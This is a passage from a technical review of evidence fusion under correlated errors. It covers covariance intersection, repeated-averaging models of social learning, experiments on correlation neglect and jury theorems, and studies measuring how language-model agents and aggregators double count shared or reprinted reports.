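If two estimates each have variance 1, half d and half e, then with w = 1/2 each term is 1/(1 + 0.5). The fused precision is 1.33 and the variance is 0.75, midway between the variances from naive fusion and full caution. The effective number of reports is also 1.33, because that many independent reports of precision 1 would carry as much information. *Revisiting Split Covariance Intersection* (Cros, Amblard and colleagues, 2025) extends the rule to errors that share a component of known size, such as the effect of a target's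 manoeuvres, and proves that the extended rule gives the smallest safe bound for two estimates.

The same adjustment is possible with probabilities. When the second agent relied on the first agent's document half the time, two agreeing reports gave odds of 6, while one report alone gave 4. Since 4^1.29 is about 6, the two were worth 1.29 reports. An aggregator could let the weights in the geometric mean add up to 1.29 instead of 1. It would have to estimate that figure from the agents' past answers, and the figure would probably vary with the kind of question.

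Inverse covariance intersection suits estimates that overlap because they contain the same earlier estimate. It borrows the channel filter's formula, in which the node subtracts the common precision, and replaces the missing record with an upper limit:

fused precision = precision of A + precision of B − 1 / (w × variance of A + (1 − w) × variance of B)

The limit works because the common part can't contain more information than either estimate. For the trackers with variances (1, 4) and (4, 1), the precision on each axis is 1.25 − 1/2.5 = 0.85, and the variance is 1.18. The table compares the rules on these two estimates, with w = 1/2 for every rule except naive fusion.

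| Rule | Stated variance on each axis | What must be true for it to be safe |
|---|---|---|
| Naive fusion | 0.80 | The errors are independent |
| Inverse covariance intersection | 1.18 | The errors are independent except for one common estimate |
| Split covariance intersection | 1.20 | At least half of each variance is independent |
| Covariance intersection | 1.60 | Both stated variances are honest |

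The other rules also need variances that don't understate the error, but inverse covariance intersection needs more. Ajgl and Straka (2024), in *Dual Approach to Inverse Covariance Intersection Fusion*, warn that its guarantee can fail when the inputs overstate their uncertainty, when nodes reuse the fused estimates, or when the target moves. The first condition is a serious restriction because the output of any conservative rule usually overstates its uncertainty. They also complain that engineers use the terms "common information" and "data incest" without defining them properly.

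Ajgl and Straka then assumed the opposite, that two estimates share an unknown amount of noise. They found that the best bound was no smaller than under plain covariance intersection. Two agents that run the same model seem closer to this case than to that of a common document, because they share a source of error. If so, knowing that they share a model doesn't justify any extra confidence until somebody measures how often they err together.

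One could also average over the possible correlations instead of guarding against the worst. In another paper, Reinhardt, Noack and colleagues treated every correlation between two scalar estimates as equally likely. For two estimates of variance 1 with equal weights, averaging over all correlations from −1 to 1 gives a variance of 1/2, the same as under independence, because the negative correlations cancel the positive ones. But agents that read the same sources rarely have opposite errors. If only correlations from 0 to 1 are possible, the average variance is 0.75.

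### Shared errors and dishonest inputs

Covariance intersection doesn't remove an error that both inputs share. If a faulty map puts two trackers' estimates 50 metres too far east, every weighted average of the two is also 50 metres too far east. If two agents each assign a false claim a probability of 0.8 because they read the same document, the pooled probability is also 0.8. The rule only prevents their agreement from raising that probability to 0.94.

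Overconfident inputs are the greater danger for language-model agents, whose stated probabilities are rarely calibrated. Claims they give a probability of 95% often turn out true far less than 95% of the time. Suppose two agents each say 0.95 but are right only 80% of the time when they do. Pooling their estimates still returns 0.95. The aggregator can replace each 0.95 with 0.8 before pooling, but only if someone has measured the agents' accuracy on similar questions.

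For numerical estimates, the rule can favour the worst input. Suppose A correctly states a variance of 1, while B states 0.25 when its true variance is 4. Minimising the stated uncertainty gives B all the weight, so the fused estimate's true variance is sixteen times its stated variance. Forsling and colleagues mention a variant by Wang and Li that tolerates one dishonest input by letting the weights sum to less than 1, which increases the fused uncertainty.

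Most messages between agents contain no probability or variance, so the aggregator would first have to turn sentences into numbers. An aggregator that is a language model can instead work directly on the text. Researchers have tested, for example, instructing such an aggregator to count each source once.

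## People who hear the same evidence more than once

People, too, usually combine reports that reach them as sentences, with no variance attached and no record of where each report started. Someone who hears from four colleagues that a supplier is in trouble may not know that all four heard it from the same salesman. Economists call the failure to allow for such repetition "persuasion bias", a term from *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions* (DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel, 2003). In that paper's model, people's influence on the group depends on their connections as well as their accuracy.

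### Repeated averaging

The statistician Morris DeGroot described the standard model of this behaviour in 1974. Everyone starts with an estimate. In each round, everyone replaces their estimate with a weighted average of the estimates of the people they listen to, usually including themselves. The weights never change.

Golub and Jackson (2010) explain in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds* that averaging is correct in the first round if the starting estimates have independent errors and the weights match their precisions. Listening again also makes sense, because the neighbours' new estimates include information from people further away. The mistake is to keep the same weights once the estimates start to rely on some of the same evidence.

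Suppose three people estimate how many days late a shipment will be. Person 1 gives a weight of 1/3 to each person's estimate, including her own. Persons 2 and 3 each give a weight of 1/2 to their own estimate and 1/2 to person 1's. Person 1 initially estimates 21 days, and the others estimate 0. If all three are equally reliable, the best combined estimate is 7 days.

| Round | Person 1 | Persons 2 and 3 |
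|---|---|---|
| Start | 21 | 0 |
| 1 | 7 | 10.5 |
| 2 | 9.33 | 8.75 |
| 3 | 8.94 | 9.04 |
| Limit | 9 | 9 |

Person 1 has the right answer after one round but then abandons it. Persons 2 and 3 each report 10.5 to her, and she doesn't realise that those numbers are partly based on her own first estimate.

The final 9 is 3/7 of 21, so person 1's observation has ended up with 3/7 of the influence instead of 1/3. Influence follows a simple rule, that a person's share is the sum of the listeners' shares, each multiplied by the weight that the listener gives to that person. Write s₁ for person 1's share and s₂ for the share of each of the others. For person 2, the rule gives

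s₂ = s₁/3 + s₂/2

so s₂ is two thirds of s₁. The three shares must add up to 1, which makes them 3/7, 2/7 and 2/7. When all listening is mutual and everyone weights their contacts equally, Golub and Jackson note, there is a shortcut. Each share is the person's number of links divided by the total. Here the links, counting the one to oneself, number 3, 2 and 2.

Among three people this does little harm. If each starting estimate has a variance of 1, the final estimate has a variance of 17/49, or 0.347, compared with the best possible 0.333. DeGroot's people state no confidence, and the repetition changes their estimate, whereas the two trackers that kept exchanging estimates kept the same estimate and had only their confidence wrong.

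### When a network still finds the truth

The damage can be much greater in a large group. In a group of a thousand people arranged in the same way, the person at the centre listens to everyone, while the others listen only to themselves and to the centre. The centre has 1,000 of the 2,998 links, so that person's observation determines a third of the outcome. The effective number of reports is about nine, and it would stay there even if another million people joined.

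Golub and Jackson proved exactly when a growing network avoids this. The final estimate approaches the truth if and only if the most influential person's share of influence shrinks towards zero as the network grows. The starting estimates must be independent and right on average, but nobody has to be especially well informed. In networks with mutual, equally weighted links, the estimate fails to approach the truth only if one person's links remain a substantial fraction of all the links. In other networks, a small group can also prevent it from doing so if everyone else gives the group at least some fixed share of attention, even indirectly.

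A thousand people in a ring, each listening to themselves and their two neighbours, meet the condition. Each person has a share of 1/1000, so the final estimate is the plain average of all the starting estimates, even though each observation has come back to its owner many times. Repetition does not distort the estimate if every observation is repeated equally. It would still mislead anyone who became more confident with each round, as the trackers in a ring did through data incest.

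The condition applies to very large networks, and the requirements are stricter for a group of fixed size. Golub and Jackson report a result from DeMarzo and colleagues that such a group makes the best use of its information only if the weights meet an exact restriction. In the three-person example, persons 2 and 3 would have to give person 1 a weight of exactly 1/3.

Real people don't follow the rule exactly. In *Influential listeners*, Corazzini, Pavesi and colleagues (2012) tested persuasion bias in an experiment and found that a person's influence depended on listening to many others as well as being heard by many. Person 1 does both in the example, so she might have more influence than the model predicts.

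### Do people correct for repetition?

In the averaging model, people don't correct for repetition. Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, tested whether people correct for it when they have all the information they need. Participants guessed how many items an imaginary container held, and earned more for accurate guesses. Four computers, A to D, each produced an independent, noisy estimate. Participants saw A's estimate and reports from three intermediaries, which gave the average of A and B, of A and C, and of A and D.

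In one round, the computers' estimates were 12, 9, 10 and 0, so the participants saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6. They could undo the averaging by doubling a report and subtracting computer A's estimate, for example 2 × 10.5 − 12 = 9. The correct answer was the average of the four original estimates, 7.75. Averaging the four visible numbers gives 9.88, because it gives A's estimate a weight of 5/8 instead of 1/4. With those weights, four independent estimates provide about as much information as 2.3 equally weighted ones.

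A control group received the four original estimates separately. Enke and Zimmermann scored each guess from 0 (full correction) to 1 (taking every report at face value). The median score over ten rounds was 0.68 among the 47 participants who saw the averaged reports and 0.05 among the 47 in the control group. Tripling the rewards changed almost nothing (0.65 against 0.02), and people did not improve as the rounds went on. Scores varied widely, and a statistical model that sorted the participants into two types put about 17% close to the correct answer and the rest at a score of around 0.79.

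The bias makes estimates swing too far, but not consistently up or down. In the example, the true number was 10, and the people who neglected the correlation came closer than those who calculated correctly, because A's estimate happened to be close. When A's estimate is far off, the same mistake makes the guess much worse. Over the whole experiment, the group with averaged reports earned 10.25 euros on average, compared with 12.92 in the control group.

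Trading did not remove the mistake. In Enke and Zimmermann's experimental market, participants bought and sold assets whose value was the unknown number, and prices were too high or too low in the direction that double counting predicts. Making the problem easier to see did help. In a simpler version of the task, the median score fell to 0.00, and directing people's attention to the correlation also had large effects. Most participants seem to have been able to do the arithmetic but not to have realised that they needed to.

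*The Illusion of Consensus* (Yousif, Aboody and Keil, 2019) used a more natural setting in five experiments with 240 people each. In the first, participants read invented news articles about Japan's economy and rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed that it would keep improving. One group read four optimistic articles that cited four different experts, along with one pessimistic article. A second group read the same set, but with all four optimistic articles citing the same expert. A third group read only one optimistic and one pessimistic article.

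Agreement was 15 points higher than in the third group when the articles cited four experts, and 13 points higher when they cited one expert four times. The 2-point difference between these two groups was not statistically significant, even though participants could generally recall which experts the articles had cited. The result was similar when participants had to identify the sources before giving their rating, and when student essays replaced the news articles to rule out the idea that journalists had vetted the expert.

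When Yousif and colleagues also asked people directly, half said that articles with separate sources were more believable, a third saw no difference, and the others preferred a single source. Even those who favoured separate sources gave similar ratings in the two conditions, but this is weak evidence because the comparison included only about 80 people, and the 6-point difference in their ratings may have been real.

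The illusion largely disappeared in the fifth experiment, where the articles reported that students had seen a bear on a school campus. Compared with the balanced pair of articles, four witnesses raised belief by 23 points, but one witness cited four times raised it by only 4. Yousif and colleagues suggest that the illusion is strongest for claims that nobody can check by looking. People may also be partly right to treat economic forecasts and bear sightings differently. Four economists probably work from the same official statistics, so their agreement is less independent than it appears, while four students who report a bear have each seen it. Enke and Zimmermann's experiment is firmer evidence of an error, because people's ratings of the economic forecasts could not be compared with a correct one.

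Outside the laboratory, people sometimes double count less. In *Treasure Hunt*, Mobius, Phan and Szeidl (2015) gave 789 university students hints about three invented facts, such as whether Julius Caesar or Napoleon had found a treasure. About 55% of the hints were right. The students could talk to each other for four days, and 61.3% of their final answers were correct. If they had double counted, a hint that could reach a student by several routes should have had more influence. Mobius and colleagues found almost no sign of this extra influence once they allowed for hints being lost as students passed them on.

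Mobius and colleagues' explanation is that the students passed on the name of the source along with the hint, much as engineers proposed to tag sensor readings. By contrast, laboratory experiments that support DeGroot's model typically let participants exchange only their guesses. The students also had little to keep track of, because hints rarely travelled more than two steps. Mobius and colleagues suspect that double counting is worst on the topics people discuss most, because the sources of those hints are hardest to follow.

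### Jurors who judge from the same evidence

People in a group can also make the same mistake without repeating each other. Condorcet's jury theorem, introduced in the first section, depends on the voters' errors being independent. If they are, and each voter is right 65% of the time, the majority of 101 voters is right 99.9% of the time.

Jurors in a real trial all hear the same evidence, and Dietrich and List revised the theorem in 2004 to account for this. As Bara summarises their argument, misleading evidence can deceive even perfectly competent jurors, so the theorem's guarantee of near-certainty can fail.

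Suppose the evidence points to the truth in 80% of trials, and each juror separately interprets it correctly 75% of the time. A juror reaches the right verdict by reading sound evidence correctly or misleading evidence wrongly:

0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.65

Each juror is therefore exactly as reliable as in Condorcet's case. The juries are not.

| Jurors | Majority right, independent errors | Majority right, shared evidence |
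|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 65% |
| 3 | 72% | 71% |
| 11 | 85% | 78% |
| 101 | 99.9% | 80% |

A larger jury becomes very good at working out which verdict the evidence supports, but the evidence is misleading in 20% of trials, so the jury can't be right more than 80% of the time. When the evidence is misleading, a majority of three still reaches the right verdict about one time in six by misreading it, while a majority of 101 almost never does. With three jurors, the gain in accuracy is close to Condorcet's prediction, so a developer who tested a team of three agents might wrongly expect the gains to continue with a hundred.

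Shared evidence undermines Golub and Jackson's result because repeated averaging, like covariance intersection, can't remove an error that all the estimates share.

### Networks of language-model agents

Two 2026 studies at the Swiss university EPFL tested whether these models of people also describe language-model agents. Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues tested DeGroot's rule in *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*. They had groups of 20 agents discuss topics such as bitcoin, veganism and remote work for 80 rounds, using Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older Google model. A prompt gave each agent a starting position (for, against or neutral) and instructions on how much weight to give its own previous opinion. The agents wrote messages to their neighbours, and another model scored how favourable each message was to the topic.

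The agents nearly always moved towards agreement, but seldom to the position that DeGroot's rule predicts. Its predictions of whether a group would end up for, against or neutral were right 32% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. The 32% figure may exaggerate the rule's failure, because a weighted average of 20 random starting positions is usually near neutral, which leaves the rule little to predict. A better test was 150 runs in which most agents started on the same side. Groups that began strongly in favour of bitcoin could still turn against it, while groups that began against it tended to stay against it. On veganism, groups drifted towards approval.

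The speed of agreement, on the other hand, closely matched the theory. In DeGroot's model, the weights determine a number called the second-largest eigenvalue, λ₂, which is roughly the share of the disagreement that survives each round. In the three-person example it is 1/2, and any difference between persons 2 and 3 halves every round. In general, disagreement halves in

ln 2 / (−ln |λ₂|)

rounds, or about 6.6 rounds if λ₂ is 0.9. The agents' disagreement halved at about the predicted rate across 110 experiments. A developer could therefore use the formula to estimate how many rounds a group needs to reach agreement, but not to learn what the agents will agree on or whether it will be true. Golub and Jackson had already found that speed and accuracy are unrelated in the original model.

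A small addition to DeGroot's rule would produce much the same pattern. Suppose that in every round each agent gives 97% weight to the usual average and 3% to an opinion that its model acquired in training. After 80 rounds, the starting positions would determine only 0.97⁸⁰, or about 9%, of the outcome. If λ₂ was 0.9, the share of disagreement surviving each round would fall only from 0.9 to 0.87. Yazici and colleagues also suspect biases from training, though they did not test this modified rule. In Golub and Jackson's terms, the shared opinion would act like an agent that influences all the others and is influenced by none. Even a perfectly balanced ring of agents would then fail their condition, and adding agents would not help.

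In *Non-Bayesian Social Learning for Modeling Interacting Large Language Model Agents*, Firsova, Khammassi and colleagues obtained a much better fit with a different task. Their agents, running OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, had to identify a film from three candidates. In each of 15 rounds, an agent received a new descriptive tag, such as "crime", and updated its probability for each film. It then saw its neighbours' probabilities and revised its own. The study used networks of 12 and 23 agents, and some tags in the larger network were misleading.

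The theory they tested has the same two steps. An agent first applies Bayes' rule to its own new evidence, then takes a weighted geometric mean of its neighbours' beliefs, the pooling rule that covariance intersection suggests for probabilities. To predict the agents' beliefs, Firsova and colleagues asked the same model what each tag suggested on its own and put the answers into the formulas. The agents' beliefs followed the predictions closely throughout, and both networks settled on the right film, *Pulp Fiction*.

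The theory guarantees this success if new evidence keeps arriving and the agents together can tell the films apart. New tags keep moving the beliefs towards the truth, and the geometric mean keeps repeated evidence from raising confidence, though it also causes the caution described in the previous section.

The experiment's design also favoured the theory, because the prompts took the agents through the theory's two steps separately and the agents exchanged probabilities instead of arguments. *Pulp Fiction* was the right answer in both networks, so a model biased towards that film would also have looked accurate. Unlike the conformity experiments on language models, neither study had an agent defend a correct answer against a mistaken majority.

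The two studies differ in too many ways to tell which difference mattered most, but fresh evidence is a likely candidate. The bitcoin agents received none, so nothing counteracted any bias already in their model. Theory developed for people assumes that the starting opinions contain the group's information, and designers who apply it to agents should check that assumption. They can do this by running the same group twice from opposite starting positions, without giving it any evidence. If the group reaches the same conclusion both times, the agreement probably comes from the model.

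## One document read by many agents

The agents that discussed bitcoin in the previous section had no evidence, while those that identified a film received new evidence every round. Many real teams fall between these cases because several agents read the same document. For example, sixteen agents might each work out a firm's revenue from the same annual report. They don't copy each other, and each can make its own mistakes, so their combined answer should be more reliable than one reader's but less reliable than that of sixteen readers with separate sources. In *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, Bara calculated how much more reliable, then measured it with language-model agents.

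### When a report adds nothing

In computer security, a Sybil attack is one participant pretending to be many. Bara calls a new report an "epistemic Sybil" if it meets the condition from the first section, I(Θ; Z | R) = 0, and so leaves the posterior unchanged. The definition does not depend on who wrote the report or how it is worded, so two agents from rival companies can supply a single piece of evidence between them, and two copies of one agent can supply two pieces if they read different documents.

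Whether a report adds anything also depends on what the aggregator already has. If an agent condenses an auditor's letter into one line, an aggregator that has the letter learns nothing new from that line. An aggregator that has only the line may still learn a lot from the details it omits.

A theorem called the data-processing inequality sets an upper limit. If E is the document and Y is everything that agents produce from it, then

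I(Θ; Y) ≤ I(Θ; E)

A thousand reports on the auditor's letter can't contain more information about the firm than the letter does. The inequality assumes that the agents add nothing of their own, which is doubtful for language models. An agent told only to paraphrase the letter might correct a figure it remembers from training, and its paraphrase would then contain evidence the letter doesn't. Bara ran the experiments on fictional firms to prevent this.

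### Why the reports alone can't settle it

Suppose a claim has a prior of 0.5, and an aggregator receives two reports that it is true. The aggregator knows that each reporter is right 70% of the time, but not whether the second reporter worked independently or copied the first. If the second report is a copy, the correct posterior is 0.70. If it is independent, the correct posterior is

0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²) = 0.49 / 0.58 = 0.845

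The two reports look the same in both cases, so a rule that reads only the reports has to give the same answer in both. The correct answers are 0.145 apart, and any single number is at least half that distance, 0.072, from one of them. The best compromise is 0.772, which is wrong by 0.072 either way. Picking an answer at random doesn't help, because the average error is still at least 0.072 in one of the two cases. For reporters who are right with probability p, the smallest possible error is

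p(1 − p)(2p − 1) / (2[p² + (1 − p)²])

This error never exceeds about 0.075 for two reports, but by the same argument it is larger for bigger groups. Ten independent reports would justify near certainty, while ten copies of one report would still justify only 0.70, so a rule that gives the same answer in both cases must be wrong by at least about 0.15 in one of them.

Naive fusion gives 0.845, which is correct if the reports are independent, while the geometric mean gives 0.70, which is correct if they are copies. Bara concludes that no rule of this kind can both ignore copies and give independent confirmation its full weight.

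If an aggregator knows that half of all pairs of reports are copies, Bayes' rule gives a belief of 0.753 whenever two reports agree. This belief is calibrated, since the claim will be true for 75.3% of agreeing pairs over many cases, even though it is too high for every pair of copies and too low for every independent pair.

A history of answers helps too. Two independent reporters who are each right 70% of the time should disagree on 42% of questions, so the chance that they would agree on 20 questions in a row is about 1 in 50,000. Learning from history becomes much harder in larger groups. *Sample Complexity of Forecast Aggregation* (2022) proves that the number of past cases needed can grow exponentially with the number of experts if their answers can depend on each other in arbitrary ways. If the experts' answers are independent given the truth, the number needed has an upper limit that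 doesn't depend on how many experts there are. An aggregator for a large group therefore has to assume some simple form of dependence or rely on provenance records, which can't rule out a common source that nobody wrote down.

### The effective number of reports

The simplest useful assumption is that every pair of reports has the same correlation. Suppose a document states a firm's revenue with an error of variance d, and each agent that reads it adds a reading error of variance e. The reading errors are independent of each other. A single report then has a variance of d + e. Averaging m reports reduces only the reading errors, so the average has a variance of

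d + e/m

Two reports have only the document's error in common, which makes the correlation between their errors r = d/(d + e). The effective number of reports is the number k of independent reports, each with variance d + e, whose average would be equally good. Setting (d + e)/k equal to d + e/m and solving for k gives

k = m / (1 + r(m − 1))

| Correlation r | 2 reports | 8 reports | 32 reports | Unlimited reports |
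|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.82 | 4.71 | 7.80 | 10 |
| 0.33 | 1.50 | 2.42 | 2.85 | 3.03 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.78 | 1.94 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.05 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 |

Even a correlation of 0.1, which is easy to overlook in a pair of agents, makes 32 reports equivalent to fewer than eight independent ones. Two reports with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 1.33 independent reports, the same figure that split covariance intersection gave for two estimates whose variances were half shared.

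The result for sources of information is much older than language models. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and that the upper limits tend to be "remarkably low". Survey statisticians had used the same formula since the 1960s to correct for interviewing several people from one household or village. Wu (2026), in *Split the Labor*, proposed grouping sources that share an author or document and applying the formula within each group. Wu did not claim that the method is exact, but Bara showed that it is if the errors are normally distributed and equally correlated.

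For yes-or-no claims, the formula is only an approximation. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) derives it for repeated attempts that are either right or wrong, but uses it to measure how precisely one can estimate the share of right attempts, not how strongly they support a claim. In the first section, an agent that copied its colleague half the time had a correlation of 0.5 with it. The formula values their two agreeing reports at 1.33 independent reports, and the exact figure was 1.29. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) calculates that three agreeing reports with an accuracy of 65% and a correlation of 0.3 are worth exactly 1.70 independent reports, while the formula gives 1.88. In both examples, the formula slightly overstates the evidence.

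### The ceiling set by the document

As m grows, e/m approaches zero and d remains. Even many readings can at best recover what the document states, including its mistakes. The effective number of reports therefore approaches 1/r, shown in the last column of the table.

Additional readers help more when agents often misread the document. In that case e is large compared with d, the correlation r is low, and averaging several readings removes a good deal of error. If agents read the document perfectly, e is zero, r is 1, and every report after the first is effectively a copy of it. Sending several agents to the same document should therefore help less with better models, although each report is more accurate.

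The juries in the previous section, which shared one body of evidence, had the same kind of ceiling. *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) also proved that such a jury may be unable to establish guilt beyond reasonable doubt, no matter how many jurors it has.

### Thirty-two readings of one memo

Bara first checked the theory in a simulation where the document's error and the reading errors had equal variances. Under naive fusion, the 95% interval contained the truth 92% of the time with two reports from one document, 83% with four, 69% with eight and 38% with 32. With the correct formula, coverage stayed at 95%.

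The main experiments used more than 20,000 calls to one small Claude model. Each case was a fictional firm whose true quarterly revenue came from a normal distribution with a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100. The agent read a memo whose figures added up to a total that typically differed from the true revenue by 50. The memo never stated this total, so the agent had to calculate it from three segments. The memo gave the first segment's revenue directly, the second's as a percentage of the first, and the third's as growth over the previous quarter. For example, if hardware earned 200, software earned 80% as much, and services grew 12% from 125, the total was 200 + 160 + 140 = 500. The figures always added up exactly to the memo's total, so any difference between that total and an agent's answer was a reading error.

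To rule out that the model already knew the companies' revenues, Bara also asked it to guess them from the companies' names alone. Its typical error was about five times the error from answering with the average revenue every time.

A separate set of 100 firms supplied the two variances. The memos' errors had a variance of 2,519 and the agent's reading errors 5,108, corresponding to typical errors of 50 and 71. If the reading errors were independent, the correlation between two reports on one memo would be

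2,519 / (2,519 + 5,108) = 0.33

and 32 reports would be worth about 2.85 independent ones.

Bara then tested two formulas on 300 new firms, using 1 to 32 reports on a single memo about each firm. Both formulas combined the reports with the general knowledge that revenues average 500. One was naive fusion, and the other allowed for the shared memo. Coverage under naive fusion fell from 0.940 with one report to 0.400 with 16 and 0.263 with 32. With 32 reports, the actual error was about five and a half times the stated error. Coverage under the other formula stayed between 0.850 and 0.940.

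A second experiment kept the number of reports at 16 and increased the number of memos, each with its own independent error. With one memo, coverage was 0.400 under naive fusion and 0.860 under the other formula. The gap narrowed steadily as the number of memos rose. With 16 memos, each read once, both formulas had coverage of 0.927 and a typical error of 23. The large number of reports therefore did no harm by itself. Naive fusion did well once its assumption of independent errors was true, even though the same model had written all 16 reports.

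The comparison also suggests that 16 calls are better used to read different memos than to reread one. Reading one memo 16 times left a typical error of about 67, even when the formula allowed for the shared source. Reading 16 memos once each cut that to about a third. A company can't always find 16 independent memos, but looking for a second one would probably help more than rereading the first.

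### Reading errors that the agents share

Coverage fell as low as 0.850, although allowing for the shared memo should have kept it near 0.95. Bara found that this happened because the agents made many of the same mistakes in reading the memo, which averaging could not remove. The variance of the average report fell only from 9,177 with one report to 7,510 with 32. If the reading errors had been independent, it should have fallen from 7,627 to 2,678.

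On the 100 separate firms, the correlation between the reading errors was 0.719. Bara obtained it by comparing how much the readings of one memo varied with how far they typically were from the memo's total. They were off by about 71 but differed from their own average by only about 38. Write g for this correlation. The shared part of the reading errors now behaves like an additional error in the document, and the correlation between two reports becomes

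r = (d + ge) / (d + e) = (2,519 + 0.719 × 5,108) / 7,627 = 0.81

Thirty-two reports are then worth about 1.2 independent ones instead of 2.85, and no number of reports would be worth more than 1.23.

When Bara put the higher correlation into the formula, coverage on the 300 test firms returned to between 0.940 and 0.953. Bara tried this version only after the simpler one had failed, so the result is weaker evidence than the two planned experiments. But all the version's parameters came from the 100 separate firms, and its predicted variances were consistent with the test results for every number of reports.

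Typical errors for each method follow from these variances and from the ratios of actual to stated error that Bara published.

| Reports and method | Stated typical error | Actual typical error | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 66 | 63 | 94% |
| 32 reports, naive fusion | 15 | 84 | 26% |
| 32 reports, allowing for the shared memo | 46 | 67 | 85% |
| 32 reports, allowing for shared reading errors too | 62 | 59 | 94–95% |

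Under naive fusion, the estimate from 32 reports was worse than the estimate from one. Repetition did not change the estimated position of the anchored ship, but here the aggregator also has a prior that revenues average 500, and it should rely on that prior more when its evidence is weak. With 32 correlated reports, the prior should get a weight of about 38%. Naive fusion gave it 2% because it treated the reports as overwhelming evidence, so their errors passed into the estimate almost in full.

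Even with the best formula, 31 further readings lowered the typical error only from 63 to 59. One exact reading of the memo would have been as informative as about three of the agent's reports, which no number of the agent's own readings could match. Giving one agent a calculator would therefore have helped more than adding agents.

Other studies of repeated answers have found correlations as high as this. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), the errors in two rough numerical estimates from one model had a correlation of 0.906, so by the formula 30 answers are worth 1.10 independent ones. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports a wider range for models that judged the same items ten times. On one benchmark, the ten judgements were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones, depending on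 the model and the prompt. Model size made no apparent difference.

Bara's figure of 0.719 applies only to one weak model and one kind of sum. The model's arithmetic was unreliable, and a current leading model would probably make almost no reading errors on such short memos. Bara also tried a larger model, but its interface had no setting for the randomness of its answers, so repeated calls could not provide independent samples. Real documents are also ambiguous in ways that these memos were not, and readers of an ambiguous contract may differ for reasons unrelated to arithmetic.

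The aggregator in every test was a formula, so the fall in coverage to 0.263 measures the effect of treating 32 readings as independent. A language model aggregating the same 32 reports might do better or worse.

### Removing reports that look alike

When there is no record of sources, an obvious remedy is to merge reports that resemble each other. Bara tested one common way of doing this. A program turned the explanation in each report into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It grouped the reports whose embeddings were close enough and counted each group as one source. It then averaged the estimates within each group and combined the averages by naive fusion.

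For each of 200 firms, four reports were based either on one memo or on four separate memos. Independently of the number of memos, the reports' explanations used either similar or different vocabulary. In a pilot, Bara asked the agents to write in different styles, but this changed how accurately they read the memos. In the final version, ordinary software replaced the agents' explanations with text from two sets of templates and left their estimates unchanged.

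Changing the wording of the reports changed the inferred number of sources by 1.425 on average. Increasing the number of memos from one to four changed it by 0.040, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. When reports on a single memo used dissimilar wording, the program counted them as separate sources, and coverage was 12.5 percentage points lower than with similar wording.

Changing the merging threshold didn't solve the problem. At a threshold tuned on other firms, the program merged 62% of the similarly worded pairs from different memos and separated 85% of the dissimilarly worded pairs from the same memo. At every threshold, at least one of these error rates was 84% or higher.

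This failure was almost inevitable because the software that wrote the explanations never used the agents' own text, so the explanations contained no trace of which memo an agent had read. Bara describes the test as deliberately artificial. It shows that paraphrasing can defeat this kind of program, which matters if someone wants to disguise copies, but it doesn't estimate how often the program would fail on reports that agents had written themselves. Such reports might quote a distinctive phrase or repeat an unusual figure from their source. Siboni and colleagues' router used such traces, and it had an easier task because it compared each message with the sender's own evidence instead of with other messages.

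The program also ignored the spread of the estimates in Bara's reports. Readings of one memo typically differed from their average by about 38, while reports on different memos would have varied by about 87, so four unusually close estimates are more likely to come from one memo. An aggregator that compared the numbers as well as the wording might have detected some of the duplication, although four accurate reports on four accurate memos would also be close together.

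## Reprinted news and repeated reports of one clinical trial

Unlike the formulas in Bara's tests, a language model acting as the aggregator might notice that several reports share an evidence root. News is a good test of this because newspapers often print the same story. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, measured how often that happens and then showed copied reports to four models.

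### How much news is copied

A program compared the wording of 200,000 English-language articles that 6,877 outlets published between 2017 and 2019. It matched 18.9% of the articles to a nearly identical one from another outlet. The true share is probably higher, because the sample held only about 28% of the collection it came from, so many articles' counterparts were missing.

Metales and colleagues sorted 150 linked pairs. Of these, 52 carried the same news-agency story, 40 came from papers with the same owner, 22 were syndicated columns or broadcasts, eight reproduced one press release, and one was a republished article. The other 27 were false matches, such as two login pages with the same text. Removing such standard text eliminated nearly all the false matches and left the overall share at 18.9%.

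### Three reprints instead of one report

Metales and colleagues then asked four models to judge whether claims were true. They used 80 false claims about invented people, such as that Ta Tasken was born in Lima. The models couldn't know anything about these people from training, so they had only the reports as evidence. Each report consisted of the name of an invented outlet and one sentence stating the claim. The table gives the percentage of the false claims that each model accepted.

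| What the judge reads | Llama 3.2 | phi4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6 | 21 | 93 | 64 |
| Three identical reports, three outlets | 71 | 90 | 100 | 76 |
| Three identical reports, one outlet | 0 | 62 | 100 | 61 |
| Three reports in different words | 34 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Three identical reports, with a note that they are one wire story | 74 | 82 | 79 | 0 |
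| Ten identical reports, with the same note | 51 | 57 | 20 | 0 |

The judges accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates as false ones, because nothing in the reports distinguished the two, so accepting a false claim was not in itself a sign of poor judgement. The more important result is how much the copies changed the judges' answers. Llama 3.2 and phi4 were much more likely to accept a claim when given three reprints instead of one report. The rise for Gemini 2.5 Pro was not statistically significant, and Gemini 2.5 Flash already accepted almost any single report.

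Identical reports can still be independent, as Bara's proof implies, so even the large rises are not clearly errors. The rows with the note are a better test, because a judge told that all the reports are one wire story should accept the claim about as often as it does on one report. With the note, Llama 3.2 still accepted 74% of the claims, compared with 6% on one report, and phi4 accepted 82%, compared with 21%.

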